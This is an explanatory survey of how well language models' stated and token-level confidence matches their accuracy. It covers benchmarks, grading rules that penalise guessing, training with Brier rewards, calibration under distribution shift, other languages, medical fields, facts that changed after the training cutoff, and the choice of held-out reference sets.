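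## Tests of the confidence that models state

Most language model users see only the model's text. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench* that many commercial services also restrict access to token probabilities. A developer could still estimate the probability of an answer by sampling, but that takes dozens of replies per question. Asking the model how sure it is takes one extra sentence in the prompt and works with any model.

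A model's stated confidence is itself predicted text. In pretraining, a model learns to write "90% sure" where people would have written it about their own beliefs. Cross-entropy doesn't measure whether that figure matches how often the model's answers are right. A reward for right answers doesn't either, because it is the same whatever figure the model writes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that found stated confidence tends to be too high, perhaps because models imitate how people express certainty.

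### Ways of asking

Researchers mostly use these methods:

- **A percentage.** The tester asks for a number from 0 to 100. The ConfidenceBench prompt explains that 100 means certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options.
- **A verbal scale.** The model picks a phrase. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer seven, from "very low" to "very high", and convert them to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.
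- **P(True).** The tester reads the softmax probability that the model calls a proposed answer true, as Kadavath and colleagues did.

The tester chooses the number that each word on a verbal scale stands for, and this choice affects the result. On the seven-step scale, "high" becomes 0.83, so a model that is right 95% of the time when it writes "high" looks underconfident by 12 percentage points. P(True) is not strictly stated confidence, because it requires access to token probabilities. It is better than the probability of the answer itself in one respect, which is that it doesn't depend on how many ways the answer can be worded.

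Models tend to state their confidence in round numbers, which leaves many answers tied and makes the numbers less useful for ranking. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) break the ties by averaging the possible numbers, weighted by their token probabilities. If a model would write 70 with a probability of 0.2, 80 with 0.5 and 90 with 0.3, its confidence becomes 81. This average ranked answers better than the stated number did, but it again requires token probabilities.

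Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found that confidence methods with good calibration scores often produced estimates that shifted when the prompt was reworded, or barely changed when the answer did.

### Stated numbers against token probabilities

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues reported that the confidence that chat models state is better calibrated than their token probabilities. Post-training had made token probabilities unreliable, so the result appealed to other researchers, who also began asking models to state their confidence.

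More recent figures are much less encouraging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried all three methods on MMLU with the same six open models whose letter probabilities they had tested. These are the average ECEs:

| Version of the model | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Post-trained, plain text | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |

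The top row is the best evidence that pretraining doesn't tie the percentages a model writes to its accuracy. These base models' letter probabilities were well calibrated, but the percentages they wrote were off by 39 points on average. Post-training made all three measures worse.

The errors are so large partly because the tester asked about each of the four options in turn, and three of them are always wrong. The four confidences should add up to 100%, but for chat models judging answers in their own messages, the total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. At 315%, the average confidence is 79% for options that are right 25% of the time, so the ECE is at least 0.54.

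So these results don't refute Tian and colleagues. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every option of a four-option question, and the option it would choose is right 75% of the time. A test of only the chosen answers finds an error of five percentage points, while a test of all four options finds an error of 55. The larger error reflects a real weakness, because the stated confidence hardly depends on the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no clear separation between the confidences that models gave to correct and incorrect options.

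### Answers presented as the model's own

The same researchers then tested whether it matters who appears to have given the answer. They kept the question and the answer fixed and placed the answer either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own:

| Method | Average rise in confidence | ECE, model's message | ECE, user's message |
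|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 18 points | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Verbal scale | 27 points | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The size of the effect varied widely. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in the larger Qwen3 model and under two points in the larger Llama. In GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the rises were 8, 11 and 22 points on the three methods. The effect also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options.

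Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. In their explanation, the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but the tester put every option in the model's message, including ones the model would never have picked, and confidence still rose. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite result.

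One recommendation is to paste the model's answer back in as if the user had suggested it, then ask the model how confident it is in that answer. This takes almost no extra work, but I don't expect it to work equally well everywhere.

The prompts' wording changed along with the answer's position ("your answer" became "the answer"), so position may not explain the whole effect. Also, when three of every four options are wrong, anything that lowers confidence improves the ECE. The answers these models chose were right 58% to 83% of the time, so the same reduction in confidence could make some of them underconfident. The tests without listed options used one answer per question and still showed an improvement, which lessens this concern.

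### Measurements of commercial models

ConfidenceBench tests stated percentages in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private, so that no model could have trained on them. There are 50 of each kind:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it;
- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option;
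- exact words from well-known books;
- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Each model answered every question three times. A volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The last column below is the Brier score each would have received by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
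|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Volunteer | 71% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models' stated confidence is clearly informative, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's is no better than stating the same figure every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done far better by stating 55% every time. Nearly all its figures were close to 25% or above 80%.

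ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different yardstick, the score of 0.1875 that a random guesser earns by always stating 25%. Five models did worse than that. But this doesn't show that they were badly calibrated, because a model that is right 58% of the time and always states 58% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.244. The Brier score is hardest to keep low when accuracy is near 50%.

On the unknowable questions, models usually stated 25% confidence, as they should for a blind guess, but were right far more often than that. The options may have contained hints, though the volunteer got only 28% of the questions right.

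The test used 200 questions and one volunteer, so the differences at the top of the table are too small to matter. All three companies have since released newer models.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. The size of this gap depends on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and most were underconfident on easy science questions. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder.

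Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. Each prompt gives a person's sex and minimum age, and the model guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true chance for any guess, so the researchers can compare each stated figure with a known probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome. For the one-year range, the models stated an average chance of 34%, but the true chance was under 10%.

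They then calculated how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its stated confidence was almost the same for a one-year range as for a 20-year range. DeepSeek-R1's slope was 0.053. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on this test, compared with 0.150 for the other six, although both groups guessed almost equally well.

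Difficulty has a large effect on other tasks too. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports the gap between stated confidence and accuracy for 12 models on standard and hard tasks. From the standard to the hard tasks, the gap grew from 11 to 37 points for the GPT model, from 10 to 34 for Gemini, and from −3 to 20 for Claude. When asked to rate their ability instead of their confidence, 11 of the 12 models had a smaller gap on the standard tasks.

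### How often models guess

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 private questions that models answer in free form and without tools. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

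This rate is not a calibration error, because it involves no stated confidence and leaves out every right answer. A model that answers every question with 30% confidence and is right 30% of the time has a rate of 100% but is perfectly calibrated. A model that answers only when it would be right, and states 60% confidence each time, has a rate of zero but is underconfident by 40 percentage points.

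The rate doesn't show how reliable a model's answers are either. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports an accuracy of 39% and a rate of 81% for GPT-5, and 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. If every question ends in a right answer, a wrong answer or a refusal, the results per 100 questions are:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
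| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 58% |

The two rates differ by a factor of three because one model answered more often than the other. When the models did answer, they were about equally likely to be wrong.

That tendency can change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The rate for its successor was 59%, but Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October, so the increase may not mean that guessing rose again.

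### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

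Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold t in the instructions of existing tests. A wrong answer then costs t/(1 − t) points and declining scores zero. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) points, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper prints 2, which would set the threshold at two thirds.)

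| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |

The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. On the counts above, with no penalty for errors, GPT-5 scores 39 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scores 16. With a penalty of 3 per error, GPT-5 scores −108 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scores −50, so a model that declined every question would beat both with a score of 0. Neither model was told of such a penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold. They say that without it, no single model can be best for every penalty unless it is always right.

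A stated threshold also lets researchers test calibration without asking the model for a numerical confidence. If a model declines a question at t = 0.9 but answers it at t = 0.75, its confidence should lie between those values, and 75% to 90% of such answers should be right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration.

At least one prominent ranking already penalises guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in its overall index and avoiding hallucination a 5% weight. If a model gets 40 questions in 100 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30, turning one refusal into a right answer raises its index score by about 0.06 points, and turning it into a wrong answer lowers the score by about 0.08. A guess therefore raises this model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 59%.

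### Training the stated number

Grading rules like these teach a model when to answer. For the model to learn to write an accurate percentage, the training penalty has to depend on the percentage it writes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues credit Lin, Hilton and Evans with showing in 2022 that further training can teach a model to write probabilities that track its accuracy.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

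R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty, a proper loss, so for an answer with a probability p of being right, the best q is p. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns only 0.20. The usual reward, y alone, would be 0.60 in both cases.

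Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, the model could give an obviously wrong answer, state 0% confidence, and receive no penalty. Stating 60% confidence in answers that are correct 60% of the time would bring an average penalty of 0.24.

Some proper losses cannot replace the Brier penalty here. With cross-entropy, the honest 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0%. The Brier penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1, the value of a right answer.

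*ConfTuner* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies the Brier score to the token probabilities of the possible confidence values. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 60% or 90% after answers that are right 60% of the time. The expected penalty is 0.24 for writing 60% and 0.33 for writing 90%, so training shifts probability towards 60%.

Both methods need labelled answers to calculate the penalty, and a proper loss favours accurate percentages only on questions like those used in training.

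## Tests on tasks unlike the training data

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence. It gets 740 of 900 right on a common task and 60 of 100 right on a rare one. Like the earlier model that answered geography and law questions, it is calibrated overall, with 800 answers right, but it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the rare task. Its overall accuracy doesn't show this because the model is underconfident by about two points on the common task, which has nine times as many answers.

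### Why training may leave a rare task uncorrected

A rule that adjusts confidence without using the question can't help here, because the model is already calibrated on the pool. The model can improve only by recognising the rare task and lowering its confidence on that task to 60%.

That correction lowers cross-entropy by 0.105 nats per rare answer. The average reduction over all the training data is this figure multiplied by the task's share of the data. It is about 0.01 nats if the task makes up a tenth of the data, but about 0.0000001 nats if the task makes up a millionth. In the second case, almost any small improvement on common text would lower the average cross-entropy more.

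Better calibration on a task that never appears in training does not lower the training loss. The model's confidence on such a task depends entirely on what it carries over from other tasks. This can work well, for instance if the model has learned that unfamiliar names usually go with wrong answers.

Multicalibration is a stricter condition that rules out such hidden errors. It requires calibration within each of a chosen collection of groups:

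P(correct | confidence = c, question in group g) = c, for every c and every g in the collection

The groups can overlap, so one question might count as medical, Swahili and arithmetic. Someone has to choose which groups to include, because a model that is ever uncertain can't be calibrated on every possible group. A group with a single answer is either all right or all wrong, so the model would be calibrated on it only if its confidence were 1 or 0.

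Multicalibration matters most when the mix of questions changes. If the model above were given 100 common questions and 900 rare ones, its accuracy would fall to 62% while its confidence stayed at 80%. A model calibrated separately on common and rare questions would remain calibrated under any mix of the two.

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues relies on a condition of this kind, with each test set as a group. Their good results for base models on four datasets therefore show calibration over each dataset as a whole, but don't establish it for smaller groups, such as the medical questions in TriviaQA.

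### Three ways a distribution can shift

The inputs can change while the right answer to each question stays the same. For example, a model trained mostly on English exam questions might be given the same exam in Swahili. A model that gave the true probability for every question would stay calibrated after this change, but a model that is calibrated only on average might not.

Base rates can change too. Suppose half the patients at a specialist clinic have a certain disease, and a model correctly gives an 80% chance of it to patients with a particular set of symptoms. The symptoms raise the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a factor of 4. In a general practice where the disease looks the same but only 10% of patients have it, the same symptoms raise the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. A model that still gives 80% is overconfident by 49 points.

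Finally, the relation between the input and the right answer can change. When a football club replaces its coach, the same question, "Who coaches the club?", has a new answer.

Real shifts often combine all three. A hospital in another country may have patients who describe their symptoms differently, a different mix of diseases and different treatment guidelines.

### Early tests on fine-tuned models

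The first experiments used small models fine-tuned to choose among a few labels. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two models pretrained to fill in missing words, on three tasks. They then tested each model's uncorrected output probabilities on held-out examples from the same dataset and on a different dataset for the same task.

| Task | Model | Accuracy, same dataset | Accuracy, other dataset | ECE, same dataset | ECE, other dataset |
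|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | BERT | 90% | 74% | 0.025 | 0.070 |
| | RoBERTa | 91% | 79% | 0.019 | 0.036 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | BERT | 90% | 88% | 0.027 | 0.085 |
| | RoBERTa | 91% | 87% | 0.023 | 0.096 |
| How does the scene continue? | BERT | 79% | 34% | 0.025 | 0.126 |
| | RoBERTa | 82% | 42% | 0.018 | 0.119 |

ECE rose two- to sevenfold in all six cases. The drop in accuracy was a poor predictor of the rise in ECE. On the sentence-meaning task, RoBERTa's accuracy was only four points lower on pairs of tweets than on pairs of questions, but its ECE was four times as high.

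The models became less confident on unfamiliar data. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so RoBERTa's average confidence must have fallen from at least 80% to at most 54% on the hardest dataset. Its accuracy fell even more. An older type of network without pretraining was much worse calibrated on the same dataset, with an ECE of 0.404.

Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021) found in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification* that fine-tuned models were usually poorly calibrated before any correction, especially on data from a different source.

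Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, challenged the idea that a shift always does harm. They fine-tuned T5 and RoBERTa and tested them on both harder and easier datasets. These are some of the results for T5:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence inference) | MNLI | 87% | 95% | 0.084 |
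| | ANLI (harder) | 31% | 86% | 0.543 |
| DynaSent (difficult sentiment examples) | DynaSent | 78% | 87% | 0.084 |
| | Amazon reviews (easier) | 87% | 95% | 0.087 |
| | DSC (easier) | 90% | 94% | 0.045 |

On ANLI, T5's accuracy fell by 55 points but its confidence fell by only nine, which left the model extremely overconfident. On the easier datasets, ECE fell in three of the four cases across the two models and barely changed in the fourth.

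Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of datasets. Desai and Durrett deliberately picked tasks where accuracy drops sharply on the second dataset. The raw probabilities show the same hard-easy effect as stated confidence, so a harder test made these models more overconfident and an easier one usually made them less so. The easier test helped only because the models began overconfident, and a model that began well calibrated could become underconfident.

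Chen and colleagues also dispute Desai and Durrett's claim that their models are calibrated on the original datasets. They object that such models are simply right most of the time and confident about everything, and point out that T5's average confidence in its wrong answers on MNLI was 84%.

That figure is worrying for a user, but it shows weak discrimination, which even a perfectly calibrated model can have. It isn't evidence of miscalibration. A better argument for miscalibration, from the same paper, is that confidence kept rising during fine-tuning after accuracy had levelled off. Two researchers could therefore get different calibration errors from the same model and dataset by stopping fine-tuning at different times.

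Chen and colleagues also gave the models inputs with no right answer. After fine-tuning to label text as positive or negative, RoBERTa averaged 96% confidence on strings of random words, and T5 averaged 84%. Both had learned to choose between two labels and had never seen an input that fit neither.

### A predictor trained on trivia

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether calibration learned on one task carries over to others. They added an output to their 52-billion-parameter base model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the probability that the model would answer correctly. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They fine-tuned the whole network on these labels with cross-entropy, a proper loss.

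The "I know" predictor shows how training with a proper loss on one set of questions affects predictions on another, although its output is not a token probability. One version was trained only on trivia, while the other was also trained on arithmetic, Python programming problems and LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Neither was trained on GSM8K.

| Test | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks |
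|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.151 | 0.145 | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.194 | 0.042 | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.431 | 0.108 | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python problems | 0.164 | 0.109 | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.200 | 0.121 | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictor trained only on trivia was very well calibrated on trivia questions it had not seen. But on LAMBADA it gave low scores to nearly everything, including passages the model could complete. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get. Training on all four tasks reduced the score to 0.108.

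A predictor can rank problems well on a new kind of task and still give poor probabilities. On arithmetic, the predictor trained only on trivia separated the problems the model could solve from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score, where lower is better, was more than four times that of the predictor that had also trained on arithmetic.

On unfamiliar tasks, the trivia-only predictor was mostly underconfident, unlike the fine-tuned classifiers. GSM8K is the most informative case because it was new to both the trivia-only version and the more widely trained one. The more widely trained version was better calibrated on it, but its remaining error was overconfidence instead of underconfidence, so the direction of the first version's error did not predict the direction of the second's.

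In the multiple-choice tests, the same base models' letter probabilities stayed much better calibrated across the varied tasks in BIG-Bench. Much of the difference is probably because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than four sets of labelled questions do, though listing the options also helped.

### Other languages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families, mostly post-trained, on multiple-choice questions in over 100 languages. Human translators had produced the questions, so the subject matter was the same in every language. Each prompt contained eight worked examples in the language being tested, and the confidence was the uncorrected probability of the chosen option. These are some results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model on a translated version of MMLU:

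| Language | Accuracy | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Portuguese | 50% | 47% | 0.71 |
| German | 44% | 34% | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 43% | 24% | 0.62 |
| Swahili | 32% | 32% | 0.61 |
| Yoruba | 27% | 29% | 0.58 |

Llama was close to calibrated on average in English and Portuguese, but underconfident by 10 points in German and 19 in Japanese. In Swahili and Yoruba its average confidence matched its accuracy quite well, mainly because both were low. An average can also hide overconfidence on some questions that cancels underconfidence on others. AUROC was lower in every other language than in English, so the probabilities were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

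Some of the underconfidence may come from the answer format. The top option's probability averaged 24% in Japanese. It could never be below 25% if the four options' probabilities had been rescaled to sum to 1, so some of the probability went to other tokens. This is the format uncertainty that He and colleagues described in base models. Several accuracies also suggest a format problem. For example, Mistral's model got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right, when random guessing among the options would get 25%, probably because it failed to reply with an option. However, Zhou and colleagues report that the gap between English and other languages persisted under two other ways of scoring the answers, so format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

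The paper's headline result is that Llama's ECE is 0.046 in English and averages 0.231 in the other languages. I would not rely on that average. Under the usual definition, the square of the ECE can't exceed the Brier score for the same confidences. Mistral's reported ECE in Bengali is 0.497, which squares to 0.247, but its Brier score is only 0.117. The paper must therefore have calculated ECE differently, perhaps by giving too much weight to bins with few answers. The average confidences and accuracies don't have this problem.

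Aya, a model family designed for many languages, erred in the opposite direction, with average confidence of 77% and accuracy of about 49%. It was also overconfident in English, so training on many languages doesn't ensure calibration in any of them. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller gap in ECE between English and other languages in Qwen3, whose pretraining covered 119 languages, than in Qwen2.5, whose pretraining covered 29. This fits the idea that training corrects a model's probabilities on the kinds of text that are common in its data. But the ECE is the same doubtful measure as before, and the gap in AUROC was no smaller in Qwen3.

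They also found that Llama tended to have lower Brier scores in languages with more web pages, with a rank correlation of −0.59. This supports the idea less strongly than a direct measure of calibration would, because the Brier score also reflects discrimination.

The same model can be underconfident on one task and overconfident on another. On maths word problems with written reasoning, Zhou and colleagues measured Llama's confidence by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Accuracy was 64% in English and 18% in Bengali, and the reported ECE rose from 0.154 to 0.691. An error that large at such a low accuracy points to severe overconfidence. The same model's option probabilities, by contrast, were mostly too low outside English. A model can assign high probability to each token of a fluent Bengali solution even when the solution is wrong.

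### Specialist fields

Further training on a specialist field might improve calibration there. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared the general Llama 3.1 chat model with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. In one test, the models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options, given a passage from a patient's record. In the other, they had to decide whether a term in such a passage was jargon.

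The general model was more accurate on both tests (76% to 74% on definitions and 59% to 53% on identifying jargon). It was also better calibrated on both, while the medical model was overconfident at high confidence levels.

In the second test, the overconfidence came from the medical model calling ordinary terms jargon. It made this mistake on 367 of the 368 terms that only it got wrong. Half the terms in the test were jargon, but the model behaved as if nearly all of them were. This resembles a base-rate error, perhaps because its medical training contained so many technical terms. On the errors that only the medical model made, the logits of its two possible answers differed by 3.04 on average, which corresponds to a confidence of about 95%, compared with 1.64, or about 84%, on the errors that only the general model made.

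This result shows that fine-tuning on data from a field can make calibration worse on tasks from that field. The training data and the jargon tests were both medical, but they posed different problems. The result comes from one pair of models, both of which had been through post-training, so it doesn't show how a base model would do on the same terms.

*Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) got much better results from a closer match between training and use. It used small BERT models specialised for the field to estimate the probability that a report contained an inconsistency. Models with six or more layers had an ECE of 0.027 to 0.033 without correction, but a four-layer model had an ECE of 0.165, so specialising was not enough by itself. The better results show that raw probabilities can be reliable in a specialist field, but not that they would stay reliable on another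 hospital's reports.

Averaging token probabilities can also overstate a model's confidence in technical terms. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which the model split into five tokens. The model gave the first token, "Ant", a low probability and the rest high ones, and the average was 0.754. If the first token had a probability of 0.244 and the other four had a probability of 1, for example, the geometric mean of all five would be 0.754, but the model would write this diagnosis less than a quarter of the time.

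Sampling many answers avoids this problem, but according to the same study, models favour common illnesses such as flu over rare ones, so the sampled answers may agree on a common diagnosis more often than the clinical evidence warrants. A clinic that sees mostly rare diseases would encounter this error often, even if the model were calibrated on patients in general.

Medicine is also too broad to treat as one group. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared ways of estimating uncertainty on clinical questions and found that their quality varied substantially between specialties and question types, and that no method did well on all of them. A method's good average result across a medical exam is therefore weak evidence of how well it works in cardiology or dermatology alone.

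### After the training cutoff

Events after a model's training cutoff are an extreme case, because the training text can't contain them. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable world events and found that accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for those from 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' cutoffs. The study did not measure whether confidence dropped by the same amount.

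Forecasting studies could help show whether a model's probabilities are reliable on tasks unlike its training data, but they often correct the probabilities first. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) fitted a correction on half of its forecasts and tested it on the other 72, so its corrected results are weak evidence of how reliable the raw probabilities were.

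Questions about facts that have changed since training lack the unfamiliar names that may mark a question about a new event. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six open chat models, with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, on 1,342 facts about who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. When asked who coached the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, a Llama 2 model named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique.

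The researchers tested whether a model's uncertainty revealed which facts had changed since its training cutoff, and found that it barely did. Token entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, had an AUROC close to 0.5, and so did a measure based on the meanings of repeated answers. The models' uncertainty was about the same for facts that had changed as for facts that had not.

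Suppose a model answers 100 questions about facts that can change, each with 80% confidence, and 80 of its answers were correct at its training cutoff. If 30% of the facts have since changed, including 24 of the 80 it had right, and the model still gives the old answers, only 56 are still correct. Its confidence is still 80%, so a model that was perfectly calibrated on these questions is now overconfident by 24 percentage points.

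Six models are not enough to establish Elbadry and colleagues' conclusion that no method based on a model's uncertainty can detect such changes. A model could, for instance, learn that coaches change jobs more often than companies change owners. The models' internal activations did contain some usable information that their output probabilities did not reflect. A simple classifier that read the activations detected outdated facts with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95 on facts it had not seen, but the researchers needed examples labelled as changed or unchanged to train it.

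## Measuring calibration on held-out data

Suppose a model gives an answer 80% confidence and the answer is right. That one result barely distinguishes a calibrated model, which is right 80% of the time at this confidence level, from an overconfident one that is right only 60% of the time. Asking the same question a hundred more times doesn't help, because the repeats only show how often the model gives the answer, which has no effect on whether the answer is correct.

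Measuring calibration requires a reference set, a collection of labelled examples on which to compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. The set must contain many different questions to show, for example, how often answers given 80% probability are right. The examples should be held out, which means excluding any used to train the model or to fit the calibration correction being tested.

### Which questions to count

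The accuracy of answers to which a model assigns 80% probability depends on which questions are in the set. Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. As Hájek (2007) describes it in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, an event can belong to several classes, and its probability can change with the class. Philosophers usually treat this as an objection to the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek argues that the main rival views, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, have versions of the same problem.

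*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a puzzle about people who got into a rodeo without paying.

| Group | People | Paid | Share who did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the rodeo | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Boy Scouts | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 33% |

Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that Alfred didn't pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on the group, and there are no other Canadian Scouts to compare him with. (Taken literally, the counts do settle the matter. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so somebody was both, and that can only be Alfred. With 11 payers the puzzle would work.)

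A language model's measured accuracy at a given confidence level depends on which held-out questions are counted. Suppose someone asks in Portuguese about a child's dose of a drug, and the model answers with 80% confidence. Its answers at this level might be right 80% of the time overall, 70% of the time on medical questions and 86% of the time in Portuguese. A narrower class of questions is more like the one asked, but it has fewer labeled examples from which to estimate accuracy. Other Portuguese questions about children's doses would be the best comparison, but there may be only three with labels.

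Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose two methods both match the observed accuracy on every group checked so far, but the first gives 400 answers a confidence of 0.9 and the second gives the same answers 0.6. Those 400 answers are also a group, so if 62% of them are right, the first method is wrong about the group and its developer can correct it. Methods that disagree widely therefore cannot both pass every such check. Two methods can still disagree about a single patient's dose, and no amount of data can show which is right.

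The model's intended use has to determine which held-out data to use. A clinic that will rely on a model's answers to its own patients needs to know how often answers to such patients are right, and the rate for all medical questions is only a substitute.

### What the set has to satisfy

The questions must be new to the model and resemble the ones it will get in use. The tester must use the same prompt and the same way of scoring confidence as the eventual user. The labels must be reliable, and the questions must be independent of one another. Published benchmarks can fail any of these requirements.

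If a benchmark has leaked into the training data, the model may answer from memory. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test questions have leaked, and the model gets 98% of them right with 98% confidence. On the other 700, it has 80% confidence and is right 65% of the time. The ECE is 0.105 over the whole set but 0.15 on the new questions, so the leak makes the error look 30% smaller. ConfidenceBench and AA-Omniscience keep their questions private for this reason. Questions about events after the training cutoff cannot have leaked either, but they are a suitable reference set only for people who will ask about recent events.

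Selecting questions for difficulty usually makes models look overconfident. Humanity's Last Exam tested each proposed question on several leading models and discarded those the models could answer. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right. It is perfectly calibrated on the full set, but on a test made up of the 200 questions it failed, its confidence is still 80% and its accuracy is zero.

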